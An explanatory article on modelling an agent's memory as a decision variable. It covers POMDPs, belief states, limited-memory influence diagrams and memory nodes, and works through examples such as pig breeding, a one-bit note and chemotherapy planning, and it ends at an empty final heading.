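# Modeling an Agent's Memory as an Explicit Decision Variable

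## Decisions under uncertainty and the assumption of perfect memory

In a sequential decision problem, an agent, such as a person, firm, robot or program, makes several choices in turn, and earlier choices affect what happens later. Most mathematical models of these problems assume that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. A smaller body of work instead treats what the agent stores as another choice, made under a limit, whose value depends on the later decisions that use the stored information. This work reuses the components of two standard models, the partially observable Markov decision process and the influence diagram.

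### Acting without seeing the state

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state of the world at every step, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent doesn't need memory, because the current state contains everything relevant to its decision.

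In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. It gets only observations, which depend on the state but may mislead. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. The robot may be nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of some floor without knowing which floor.

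A smaller case is easier to compute with. In 2001 Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, invented a breeder who raises a pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig fetches 1,000 Danish kroner as a breeding animal, and a diseased one fetches 300 for slaughter. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig for the disease, and the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The pig starts out ill with probability 0.10. As a POMDP the problem has these parts:

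| Part | Meaning | In the pig problem |
|---|---|---|
| States | Conditions the world can be in | Healthy or ill |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Inject or leave alone |
| Observations | What the agent can see | Positive or negative test |
| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | Chance of moving from state s to s′ after action a | A healthy pig is ill next month with probability 0.20, or 0.10 if injected; an ill pig stays ill with probability 0.90, or 0.50 if injected |
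| Observation probabilities, O(s′, a, o) | Chance of observing o on reaching s′ after a | An ill pig tests positive with probability 0.80, a healthy one with probability 0.10 |
| Rewards, R(s, a) | What the agent gains or pays | Minus 100 per injection, plus the sale price |
| Discount, γ | Factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay | None needed over four months |

The agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the problem has no end. It can also be read as a probability of 1 − γ that the process stops at each step.

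The history is the full record of the agent's past observations and actions, in order. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. The most general policies take the whole history as input. At the other extreme, a policy uses only the latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that such a policy makes the robot do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness helps, because the robot will then sometimes try the right action, but it has to remember past observations and actions to act really well.

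### The belief state

The agent can keep a belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history, instead of remembering the history itself. In the pig example, the belief state is a single number, the probability that the pig is ill.

Suppose the first test is positive. Of 1,000 such pigs, 100 are ill, and 80 of those test positive. The other 900 are healthy, and 90 of those test positive too. So 80 of the 170 positive pigs are ill, and one positive test raises the belief from 0.10 to 8/17, or about 0.47. A negative test would have lowered it to about 0.02.

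Now the breeder leaves the pig alone for a month. An ill pig stays ill with probability 0.90 and a healthy one falls ill with probability 0.20, so the belief drifts to 0.90 × 8/17 + 0.20 × 9/17 = 9/17, about 0.53. If the second test is positive as well, the same arithmetic as before takes the belief to 0.90. The general rule for getting the new belief b′ from the old belief b, after action a and observation o, is

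b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the month, the factor O accounts for the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

This summary of the history loses nothing that matters for the decision. The reason is that the past can affect the future only through the current state, and the belief already contains all that the history reveals about that state. Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, puts it as a statement about pairs of histories: if two of them lead to the same belief, they imply the same probabilities for all future states, observations and costs, whatever the agent does next. An agent that acted differently after the two would gain nothing by it. The update also needs only the old belief, the last action and the new observation, so the agent can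 throw the history away as it goes. (All this assumes that the agent has the right transition and observation probabilities. With wrong ones it will compute a wrong belief.)

The whole distribution matters, though, not just the most probable state. The pig is more likely healthy than ill after either test result, but the odds are 9 to 8 after one positive test and 81 to 2 after one negative test. A breeder who recorded only the most probable state would write "healthy" in both cases.

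A belief is hard to store exactly because it can take any value between 0 and 1, and with more states it becomes a list of such values. Two months without injections produce four histories and four different beliefs: 0.90 after two positive tests, 0.69 after a negative and then a positive, 0.20 after a positive and then a negative, and 0.06 after two negatives. Every further month adds more. A memory of B bits has only 2 to the power B values, so if the problem continues long enough, different beliefs will have to share one. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) state the dilemma in general form: a finite memory generally cannot hold the belief exactly because the belief ranges over a continuum, while the full history avoids the continuum but grows without bound.

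There are exceptions. The pig problem produces only finitely many beliefs over three tests, and there is hardly anything to store if the observations reveal the state directly. A computer can also round the number, but someone has to decide how to round it, and the rounded belief is no longer the sufficient summary just described. Finite-state controllers, which are policies that run on a fixed number of internal states, are designed to work with this loss.

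### Influence diagrams and no-forgetting

Decision analysts also encountered the same problem. They used to draw a decision as a tree with a branch for every choice and every chance event, and such trees quickly grow too large to manage. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of a replacement, the influence diagram, to the mid-1970s. An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are circles or ovals for chance events, squares or rectangles for decisions, and diamonds for utility, meaning how much the decision maker values the result. Arrows into a chance node show what its probabilities depend on, and arrows into a utility node show what the payoff depends on. Arrows into a decision node instead show what the decision maker knows when making that decision.

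Hansen (2021) explains in *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams* that any POMDP with a fixed number of steps can be redrawn as an influence diagram. Both models assume no forgetting, also called perfect recall, which means that every later decision can use everything known at earlier ones. By convention, most authors leave out the arrows that this assumption implies. A traditional diagram may therefore have no arrow from the first test to the third decision, although readers are expected to understand that the decision maker remembers the test.

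Perfect memory is a natural assumption for a single careful person making a handful of decisions, but it can make the size of a policy grow exponentially with the number of decisions. A full policy needs a table for each decision, with a row for every combination of things the agent might know at that point. With one yes-or-no observation per step, the first table has two rows, the second has four and the tenth has 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the table also includes the agent's nine earlier actions, and those were yes-or-no choices too, the tenth has 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, note that this exponential growth can persist even after removing every past observation that is irrelevant to the decision.

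Belief states are one way to avoid a table of histories, because they replace a very long list with a continuous quantity. According to Hansen, methods that use beliefs handle many steps better than methods that enumerate histories. With either approach, the modeled agent has a better memory than any real agent could have if the problem went on long enough.

### The breeder who keeps no records

Lauritzen and Nilsson described two versions of their pig-breeding example. In the first, the breeder knows all of a pig's earlier tests and injections. In the second, he keeps no individual records and has to decide from this month's test and the pig's age. To represent the second version, they introduced the limited memory influence diagram, or LIMID, in which the decision maker knows only the variables with arrows into the current decision. If there is no arrow from the first test to the second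 decision, the breeder has forgotten the first test by then.

Without records, each of the three decisions has a two-row table, which allows four rules (always inject, never inject, inject on a positive test, inject on a negative one), so there are 4³ = 64 strategies. With full records, the three tables have 2, 8 and 32 rows, and there are 2⁴² (over four trillion) ways to fill them in, although many differ only in rows that never come up.

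The records, however, are worth very little. Injecting every month gives an expected 586 kroner per pig, never injecting gives 669, and injecting after every positive test gives 718. The best strategy without records gives 727, by doing nothing in the first month and injecting only after a positive test in the second and third. The best strategy with full records gives 729, so the breeder is better off without records if keeping them costs more than 2 kroner per pig.

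The two breeders' best policies differ in the second month. With records, the best policy is to inject if both tests so far were positive (a belief of 0.90), but not if a positive test follows a negative one (0.69). The breeder without records cannot tell these pigs apart. After a positive test in the second month, his belief is 0.75, a weighted average of the two cases, and his best single rule is to inject them all. The resulting loss is small, but that says little about other cases, because the example is invented and has only three decisions and a fairly accurate test.

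Forgetting also means that the best rule for a later decision can depend on which rule the agent followed at an earlier one. The figure of 0.75 is right only for a breeder whose policy was to leave every pig alone in the first month. If his policy had been to inject them all, the figure after the same positive test would be about 0.57. With no-forgetting, the agent can settle its last decision first and work backwards, because the history it sees already includes its earlier actions. In a LIMID, this dependence means that the agent cannot always settle its decisions one at a time. Lauritzen and Nilsson describe the search for a fully optimal strategy as prohibitive in general, even though each table is smaller.

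Modelers sometimes accept this because the problem involves a team whose members cannot tell each other everything, so the missing arrows are a correct description. In other cases they give up some solution quality for a smaller problem. Khaled and colleagues model a robot that can feel the walls of the maze around it but does not know where it is. In their LIMID, the robot chooses each move without its earlier sensor readings. The convention has also spread to AI safety, where researchers draw influence diagrams to work out what an AI system would have an incentive to find out or influence. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) follows the LIMID rule that an arrow's presence or absence determines whether a decision can depend on something. It defines the value of information as the best expected utility with the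 arrow minus the best expected utility without it. Applying the same subtraction to all the breeder's record-keeping arrows at once gives the 2 kroner above.

In a LIMID, the agent makes no decision about memory, because the modeler draws the arrows before anyone solves the problem. Each arrow carries forward the full value of an existing variable, such as last month's test or injection. Suppose the breeder can make one chalk mark on each pen. He might use it to mean that the last test was positive, that the pig has ever tested positive, or that it had a positive test and no injection. These policies have different consequences for later injections, and choosing among them is part of his problem. Deleting an arrow specifies what he forgets, but to represent what he chose to keep, the diagram needs another variable, called a memory node, whose value he sets himself.

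## Storage as a choice: the memory node and its rules

A memory node holds a value that the agent sets now and sees again at its next decision. The breeder's chalk mark is a memory node with two memory states, marked and unmarked. Each month he looks at the pen and the new test result, then decides both whether to inject the pig and whether the pen will carry a mark into the next month.

Under one policy for the mark, the breeder injects no pigs in the first month and marks the pens of those that test positive. In the second month he injects only marked pigs that test positive again, then redraws the marks to show the second result. In the third month he injects any pig that has a mark or tests positive. A breeder with full records would choose the same injections, so a single chalk mark is enough to earn the full 729 kroner per pig. He erases the first test result after the second month,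 when it can no longer change what he should do.

### A policy that writes as well as acts

Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013), in *My Brain is Full*, define the general form of such a policy, which they call a free finite-memory policy. It is a function

π: O × M → A × M

where O is the set of observations, A is the set of actions and M is a finite set of memory states. The agent looks up its current observation and memory state, and the function returns an action and the next memory state. The policy is "free" because the only restriction is the size of M. Earlier schemes also fixed what the memory was for, such as holding the last few observations or counting the steps so far. In the finite-state controllers that Hansen computed, each memory state comes with one action, whereas a free policy can take different actions in the same memory state if the observations differ. (Usage varies. In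 *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, a B-bit finite-state controller is any policy whose memory fits in B bits.)

This freedom allows many policies. In any one month, the breeder with a chalk mark needs a table with four rows, one for each combination of test result and mark. Each row can hold any of four entries (inject or not, mark or not), so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables, compared with four when he has no mark. If the chalk marks can store two bits, there are 8⁸, or almost 17 million.

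The function splits into two parts:

- The writing rule chooses the next memory state from the current one and the latest observation.
- The reading rule chooses the outward action from the same two inputs.

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, give the split for policies that may randomize:

π(a, m′ | o, m) = r(a | o, m) × w(m′ | o, m, a)

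The reading rule is r, the writing rule is w, m is the current memory state, and m′ is the next one. In this version, the writing rule also takes the chosen action as an input. This input matters only when the action is random, because otherwise o and m already determine the action.

In the LIMID, each step has two decision nodes, one for the outward action and one for the memory. Both have arrows from the current observation and from the previous step's memory node. Neither has arrows from earlier observations or actions, so anything the agent still knows about them has come through the memory node. The memory node has no arrow into the hidden state, and none into a utility node unless writing carries a penalty. Any benefit from a write therefore comes from the later decisions that use it.

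### The memory-augmented problem

A limited-memory policy for a POMDP is also a memoryless policy for a slightly larger POMDP. Allen and colleagues build this larger problem by attaching the memory state to the state, the observation and the action:

| Part | Original problem | Memory-augmented problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | (s, m) |
| Observation | o | (o, m) |
| Action | a | (a, m′) |
| Transition | s moves to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′) | (s, m) moves to (s′, m′) with the same probability; the memory state is always the one the agent chose |
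| Reward | R(s, a) | R(s, a), whatever the memory state |
| Discount | γ | γ |

The observation probabilities for o stay the same, and the agent sees m without error. The pig problem then has four states, four observations and four actions. If the breeder leaves an ill pig alone and marks its pen, the pen will be marked next month, and the pig will be ill with probability 0.90 and healthy with probability 0.10.

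A memoryless policy in the augmented problem takes the current observation (o, m) and returns an action (a, m′), so it is the same function as the free finite-memory policy above. If the agent starts both problems from the same state and memory state, the function produces the same outward actions, hidden states and rewards with the same probabilities. The best memoryless policy in the augmented problem is therefore the best policy with the same number of memory states in the original. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) states a similar equivalence for meeting a requirement instead of maximizing reward: some controller with k memory states meets the requirement in the original problem exactly when some controller with one memory state meets it in the enlarged one.

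The practical benefit is that any method for finding memoryless policies can now also find policies with memory. The difficulty carries over too. As Lusena and colleagues note, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so finding the best limited-memory policy is as well. (The best full-history policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard to find, which is believed to be worse.)

Allen and colleagues describe a second way to set up the augmented problem, in which the modeler fixes the writing rule in advance and treats it as part of the environment. The memory then updates automatically. This is convenient for studying one writing rule at a time, but the agent chooses only its outward actions, not what to store.

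### Why the state is still hidden

The augmented problem is still a POMDP, because the agent sees its memory state and its observation but not the hidden state s. A breeder who sees a marked pen and a positive test still doesn't know whether the pig is ill.

Even a memory good enough to support an optimal policy may not turn the problem into a Markov decision process with (o, m) as the state. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small counterexample. The agent has three actions and must perform them in the order 1, 2, 3 to earn a reward of 1. Every observation looks the same, and the agent can choose to save one past action in memory. An optimal memoryless policy exists: with the memory empty, do 1 and save it; with 1 in memory, do 2 and save it; with 2 in memory, do 3. But if the agent starts with action 2 and saves it, it has 2 in memory, just as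 it would after doing 1 and then 2, yet action 3 earns nothing. The same observation, memory state and action lead to different rewards depending on the history, which cannot happen in a Markov decision process.

The construction requires memoryless policies. Without that restriction, a standard POMDP method applied to the augmented problem would optimize over policies that use the full history. Such policies gain nothing from the memory states, because the history already contains everything those states could store.

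The best policy with memory does at least as well as the best memoryless policy, because the agent can ignore the memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues also show that the memory is large enough to match a full-history policy if some writing rule never gives the same memory state to two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs.

### The one-bit note

The smallest useful example has one write and one read. An agent sees two independent random bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It may store one bit. Later it gets a question about either a, with probability 0.7, or b, with probability 0.3. It sees only the question and the stored bit when it answers, and it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

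Information theorists call this kind of task a random access code. They usually describe it with two people, one who encodes a message and another who has to recover part of it. The task is difficult because, as *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) points out, the encoder does not know which bit the other person will need and so cannot send only that one. In the memory version, the same agent does both jobs at different times.

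| What the agent stores | Chance of being right about a | Chance of being right about b | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Whether a and b differ (exclusive-or) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether a and b are both 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both bits, with a two-bit memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no memory, the agent guesses every answer. If it stores a, it correctly answers questions about a and guesses the rest, which earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Storing b earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

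The exclusive-or is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. If it is 1, the pair was either (0, 1) or (1, 0), and a and b are each as likely to be 0 as 1. The same is true if it is 0, so the stored bit doesn't help with either question and the agent earns 0.5. Yet the exclusive-or carries one bit of information about the pair, as much as a does.

No one-bit memory can do better than 0.85. There are 16 possible writing rules, one for each way of assigning a 0 or a 1 to the four pairs, and 16 possible reading rules, which makes 256 combinations. Alves, Gigena and Kaniewski (2023), in *Biased Random Access Codes*, show how to shorten the search. Once the writing rule is fixed, the best answer to each question is whichever value of that bit is more probable given the stored value. That leaves only the 16 writing rules to compare, each with its best reading rule:

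- Two always write the same value and earn 0.5.
- Two write a or its opposite and earn 0.85.
- Two write b or its opposite and earn 0.65.
- Two write the exclusive-or or its opposite and earn 0.5.
- Eight single out one of the four pairs, as "both are 1" does, and earn 0.75.

Randomizing doesn't help either, because a random policy's expected score is a weighted average of the fixed policies' scores. *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications* uses this argument when both questions are equally likely, in which case the best possible score is 3/4.

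The best thing to store depends on the later decision. If the question is about a with probability p, storing a earns (1 + p)/2 and storing b earns (2 − p)/2, so the agent should store b when p is below one half. A different question can reverse the ranking. If the agent only has to say whether the two bits match, storing their exclusive-or earns 1 and storing a earns 0.5. Allen and colleagues use a similar task, in which the agent sees two colors in sequence and must then turn one way if they belong to the same family and the other way if they don't. One bit of memory is enough, but the agent has to write to it twice. It stores the first color, then replaces it with a record of whether the two matched when it sees the second, so the writing rule needs the old memory state as an input.

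### The two rules have to fit each other

The meaning of a stored bit depends on how the agent reads it. If the agent stores the opposite of *a* and flips it when reading, it still earns 0.85. If it stores *a* and flips it by mistake, it gets every question about *a* wrong and earns 0.15. The value of a writing rule therefore depends on the reading rule, and vice versa. In the table below, the agent answers 0 to any question for which it does not use the stored bit.

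| | Use the stored bit to answer about a | Use the stored bit to answer about b | Ignore the stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Store b | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Always store 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that always stores 0 and ignores the memory earns 0.5, and it can't improve by changing only its writing rule or only its reading rule. A new writing rule doesn't help because the agent doesn't use what it stores, and a new reading rule doesn't help because the stored value is always the same.

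Storing b and reading the bit as b is stable too. The agent falls from 0.65 to 0.5 if it switches to storing a but still reads the bit as b, or if it keeps storing b but starts reading the bit as a. It has to change both rules together to reach 0.85.

*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013) calls a rule a local maximum policy if replacing it, with all the others held fixed, would not raise expected utility. A global maximum strategy is the best combination of rules. Team theory, which studies people who share a goal but not their information, makes the same distinction. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) notes that an optimal team strategy is always "person-by-person optimal", meaning that no member can improve it alone, but that a person-by-person optimal strategy is not always optimal for the team.

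The distinction matters because a common way to solve a LIMID is to improve one rule at a time. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) describes a procedure in which the solver replaces one decision's rule with the best one given all the others, then moves on to another decision, until no single replacement helps. If the solver starts with an agent that stores b and reads it as b, it can stop without changing either rule.

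Liu and Ihler (2012), in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with two decisions, neither of which can depend on the other. Choosing 1 both times earns a reward of 1, choosing 0 both times earns 0.5, and a mismatch earns nothing, so the agent can get stuck choosing 0 both times. In their example, this problem disappears if the agent sees its first choice when making the second, because it can then copy the first choice, which makes 1 the better way to start. The same solution does not work for the one-bit note. The agent sees its earlier choice, which is the stored bit, but it no longer sees the two bits that the choice was based on.

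Both traps in the one-bit example can be escaped because some changes don't lower the agent's average reward. The agent that stores b always answers 0 when asked about a, but it would do just as well to answer with the stored bit, since b is unrelated to a. Once it answers both questions with the stored bit, it does better to store a. When a is 0 and b is 1, for example, storing 0 earns 0.7 on average and storing 1 earns 0.3. Together, the two changes raise its average reward from 0.65 to 0.85, but a solver that accepts only strict improvements will never make the first one.

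More memory does not always remove such traps. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, on a variant of their recall task, a learner that improves its policy in small steps can settle on a suboptimal policy however many bits of memory it has. Comparing every writing rule, each with its best reading rule, guarantees finding the best pair. There are 16 writing rules to check when there are two bits to choose from, but 2³², or more than four billion, when there are five.

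## Memory variables in influence diagrams: set by hand or computed

Researchers have added memory to influence diagrams in two ways. The modeler can use knowledge of the problem to choose the rule for writing to memory in advance, which avoids a search through billions of possible rules. Or the modeler can specify only the number of memory states and let a solver find the rule.

### A record with a fixed meaning

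*A Markovian Model for Carcinoid Tumors* (Van Gerven and Díez, 2010) uses dynamic LIMIDs, which repeat the same set of nodes at every time step. In their usual form, a decision can depend only on variables from the current step and the one before. In the paper's example, a patient has an allergic reaction to a drug, but after two visits the doctor cannot know about it and may prescribe the drug again.

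Their solution is a memory variable, which is a memory node whose writing rule the modeler fixes. In the allergy example it has two values and this update table:

| Record before the visit | Reaction at this visit | Record after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" never changes back, so one bit is enough to record the allergy over any number of visits. There are 16 ways to fill in the last column, and the modeler picks this one because doctors need to know about an allergy permanently. Other records need more values, such as the 3³ = 27 needed to remember the last three results of a test that can be positive, negative or not performed.

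### Choosing chemotherapy with two memory variables

Van Gerven and Díez applied the method to high-grade carcinoid tumors, an aggressive cancer that usually starts in the midgut. Every three months, the doctor chooses between no chemotherapy, a reduced dose and a standard dose. The doctor can't observe the tumor's mass or its response to treatment. A physician who helped build the model chose three inputs for the decision:

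- The patient's general health, which has five living states, from normal to intensive care.
- The treatment history, a number from 0 to 3. It goes up by one after each three-month period with chemotherapy and down by one after each period without it, within those limits.
- A record of whether the patient has ever had severe bone-marrow depression, a dangerous side effect of chemotherapy. It follows the same rule as the allergy record.

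These inputs have 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 combinations, and the policy picks one of three treatments for each. That gives 3⁴⁰ policies, or about 12 billion billion. The model scores each policy by the patient's expected quality-adjusted life-years, minus a small penalty for chemotherapy.

The same table applies at every visit, so a solver that replaced the whole table at once would have to compare all 3⁴⁰ versions. Van Gerven and Díez instead searched in two steps. They first ran simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse policy to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it goes on. Twenty runs from random starting policies all led to the same policy, which scored 1.795. They then changed that policy one row at a time, keeping any change that raised the score, and reached 1.798. The agreement between runs is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no better policy exists.

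The best policy they found divides patients into those in intensive care, those in better health with a record of bone-marrow depression, and those in better health without one. It ignores the treatment history. Without that variable, the table would have had 10 rows and allowed 59,049 possible policies, few enough to check one by one.

The medical experts confirmed that they follow this policy in practice, but a companion paper describes a different policy, which weakens that support. In *Prognosis of High-Grade Carcinoid Tumor Patients using Dynamic Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams*, Van Gerven, Díez and colleagues used the same two memory variables to predict survival under a strategy supplied by a physician, which does depend on treatment history. It gives chemotherapy only when the history is 0 or 1, and it requires better health at 1 than at 0.

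Unlike a pure memory node, the treatment history also affects how the patient responds to further chemotherapy, so the modeler can't delete it just because the best policy ignores it. That result applies only to this summary of past treatment. Van Gerven and Díez suggest that a different summary might have been useful to the policy and raised the score. They could think of no algorithm for deciding how many memory variables to include or what each should mean, and left both choices to the modeler's knowledge and common sense.

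### Letting the solver choose the writing rule

Wu, Kumar and Zilberstein (2011), in *Influence Diagrams With Memory States*, do not give the memory a meaning in advance. They start with an ordinary influence diagram, in which the agent remembers everything, and convert it into one with k memory states in each memory node. The conversion has four steps:

1. For every decision after the first, add a memory node with k states.
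2. Give this node the same inputs as the preceding decision: the previous memory node, if there is one, and whatever information was new at that point.
3. Delete the memory node if it has no inputs.
4. Let each decision that has a memory node see only that node, the previous decision and any observations since then.

The oil wildcatter problem, a standard example in decision analysis, illustrates the procedure. A prospector decides whether to run a seismic test, then whether to drill, and finally how to sell any oil. The prospector knows nothing when choosing whether to test, so the memory node for the drilling decision would have no inputs, and the procedure deletes it. The drilling decision can still depend on the test decision and the test result, because both are recent. The memory node for the selling decision takes the test decision and result as inputs, and with k = 2 it keeps only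 one bit about them. When selling, the prospector sees this memory node, the drilling decision and the latest market information.

Longer problems benefit more from this conversion. In a ten-month version of the pig problem, converting the diagram with two memory states shrinks the last decision's table from 524,288 rows to eight. There is one row for each combination of the memory state, last month's injection decision and the new test result. The memory node's table also has at most eight rows.

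Wu and colleagues give the table sizes for the general case. Suppose that at most I variables are new at each decision, including the previous decision, that each variable has at most d values, and that the memory has k states. A decision's table then has on the order of dᴵ⁺¹ × k entries, and a memory node's table has on the order of dᴵ × k². Neither size depends on how many decisions came before. Doubling the number of memory states doubles the decision table and quadruples the memory table.

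The converted problem can never have a better optimum than the original, because the agent knows less. Wu and colleagues prove that the two optima are equal if every memory node has as many states as its inputs have combinations. The first memory node can then give each possible set of early observations its own state. Each later node combines the previous memory state with the new information, so it can also give every history its own state. But the number of states needed grows exponentially again. In the pig problem, the memory node for the third decision would need eight states and the one for the fourth would need 32. That many states are always enough, though some problems need far fewer. The breeder still earns the full 729 kroner with a chalk mark that has two states.

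### Why the memory can be a chance node or a decision node

Wu and colleagues draw the memory node as a chance node, although the agent's policy determines its value. Drawing it as a decision node would describe the same problem. As Liu and Ihler explain, one can write any decision rule as a probability table, with a 1 for the chosen option in each row and 0 for the others, or with fractions if the rule is randomized. A chance node has a probability table too, so the two kinds of node differ only in whether the solver can change the table. In the allergy example the modeler has fixed the table, so the memory is an ordinary chance node.

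Whether the memory variable is set by hand or computed, the arrows into its node must come from variables the agent can see. An arrow from the pig's true health would give the breeder a diagnosis without a test. The software may not flag this mistake. Van Gerven and Díez note that their algorithms allow policies that depend on unobservable variables, although nobody could carry out such a policy.

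Liu and Ihler also prove that the best deterministic strategy does as well as the best randomized one, so the solver can consider only deterministic strategies. This holds when each decision has its own table, but it can fail when one table applies at many steps, as in the office robot and carcinoid models.

### Learning both tables from success

To choose the tables, Wu and colleagues use expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for fitting a model when some of its variables are hidden. They first turn rewards into probabilities. If the lowest possible reward is g_min and the highest is g_max, a reward of g becomes a "success" with probability

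(g − g_min) ÷ (g_max − g_min)

When a problem has several rewards, the method picks one at random. The policy most likely to succeed then also has the highest expected utility.

The solver starts with random tables. In each round, it calculates how often each option in each row occurs together with a success, then uses these numbers as the new probabilities:

new probability of option d in row x = Σₜ P(success at reward t, d, x) ÷ the same sum over all options in row x

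In effect, the solver multiplies each option's current probability by its chance of success, then rescales the row to add up to one. It updates the memory tables the same way, with the next memory state in place of the action.

In the one-bit note example, suppose the agent answers every question with the stored bit but chooses at random what to store. If a is 0 and b is 1, the agent answers correctly with probability 0.7 when it stores 0 and 0.3 when it stores 1. The first update raises the probability of storing 0 from 0.5 to 0.7. With the reading rule held fixed, the next two raise it to 0.84 and 0.93. If both bits are 0, an agent that stores 1 is always wrong, so the first update reduces the probability of storing 1 to zero. The agent ends up storing a, which is the best rule.

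EM can still get stuck, as in the one-bit example, for instance when the agent neither stores nor uses anything informative. Also, once an option's probability reaches zero, it stays at zero, because each update multiplies the old value.

Calculating the probabilities takes the most computation. The solver has to group variables into clusters and handle each cluster as a whole, and every node must share a cluster with all its inputs. A late decision with full memory has the entire history as inputs, so its cluster is very large. Replacing most of that history with one memory node keeps the cluster small.

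### How much two memory states lost

Wu and colleagues compared EM with an exact method, Cooper's algorithm, on randomly generated diagrams. The exact method used the full history, while EM had two states in each memory node. These are some of their results for diagrams with 40 chance nodes, averaged over ten diagrams of each size:

| Decisions | Exact method | EM with two memory states | Loss in expected utility |
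|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 seconds, 5.3 MB | 0.2 seconds, 7.0 MB | Under 1% |
| 6 | 24.2 seconds, 11.5 MB | 0.4 seconds, 10.7 MB | 1.0% |
| 8 | 264 seconds, 227 MB | 1.3 seconds, 31.1 MB | 1.6% |
| 9 | Ran out of memory | 2.4 seconds, 111 MB | Unknown |
| 13 | Ran out of memory | 5.6 seconds, 207 MB | Unknown |

The loss was at most 1.6 percent whenever the exact method finished, including on diagrams with 60 chance nodes. The experiments also used two existing networks, Hepar II (a model of liver disease) and Win95pts (a model for troubleshooting printers), converted into decision problems with 13 to 18 decisions. On these, EM took about a quarter of a second and lost at most 1.5 percent, while the exact method took 11 to 47 seconds.

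The method clearly saves time and computer memory, but it is less clear how much the memory nodes improved the policies, because Wu and colleagues did not report results for the same diagrams without them. Even without memory nodes, each decision could use all the information that had arrived since the previous one, which may often have been enough. In the pig problem, a breeder with no records loses less than 0.3 percent. The random diagrams also had rewards between 0 and 100, so even a poor policy would earn something, which makes percentage losses look smaller. For nine or more decisions, where the method is most useful, there was no exact answer to compare with.

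### A problem that needs a large memory

Wu and colleagues also designed an extreme test in which the agent depends entirely on its memory. A chance node takes one of 50 equally likely values. The agent later chooses one of 50 actions, seeing only the memory node. For each value, one randomly selected action earns 1 and all the others earn 0. EM found a policy worth 0.25 with 4 memory states and one worth 0.74 with 26. Adding states beyond 26 made almost no difference, and the policy was still worth less than 1 with 50.

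With 4 memory states, the agent can take at most four different actions, so one might expect a score of 4/50, or 0.08. That would be right if every value had a different best action. But the random selection gives some values the same best action, and the agent can store the same memory state for all of them without losing anything. In a typical draw, the 50 values have only about 32 different best actions, and the four most common of these cover about 13 values. The best possible score with 4 states is therefore about 13/50, or 0.26, and EM nearly reached it. (*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) makes this a general question, asking which histories can share a memory state without making decisions worse.)

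EM did less well with larger memories. By the same reasoning, 26 states should be enough to earn about 0.88 in a typical draw, and about 32 to earn 1. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortfall at 50 states to local optima. For example, moving a value to an unused memory state helps only if the agent also responds to that state with the right action, so both rules have to change together.

Such traps are common in these problems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the general task as maximizing a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities in the agent's tables, and a polynomial can have many separate peaks. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) proved that solving a LIMID is NP-hard even when the diagram has no loops and each variable has only a few values. They also showed that no fast method is likely to guarantee a score within a fixed factor of the best, even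 for diagrams with a fairly simple structure.

Exact solvers avoid local optima but can take much longer. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, give the solver a yes-or-no variable for each option in each row of each decision table. A memory node drawn as a decision node fits this format unchanged. They report that an earlier formulation works very well on problems that repeat the same structure at every step, such as the pig problem, but performs poorly on other structures and with variables that have many values. They designed their own formulation for diagrams with many chance nodes and few decisions. Memory nodes add a decision at nearly every step, so the earlier formulation may suit diagrams with memory nodes better, as long as each node has only a few states.

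### Paying for an accurate memory

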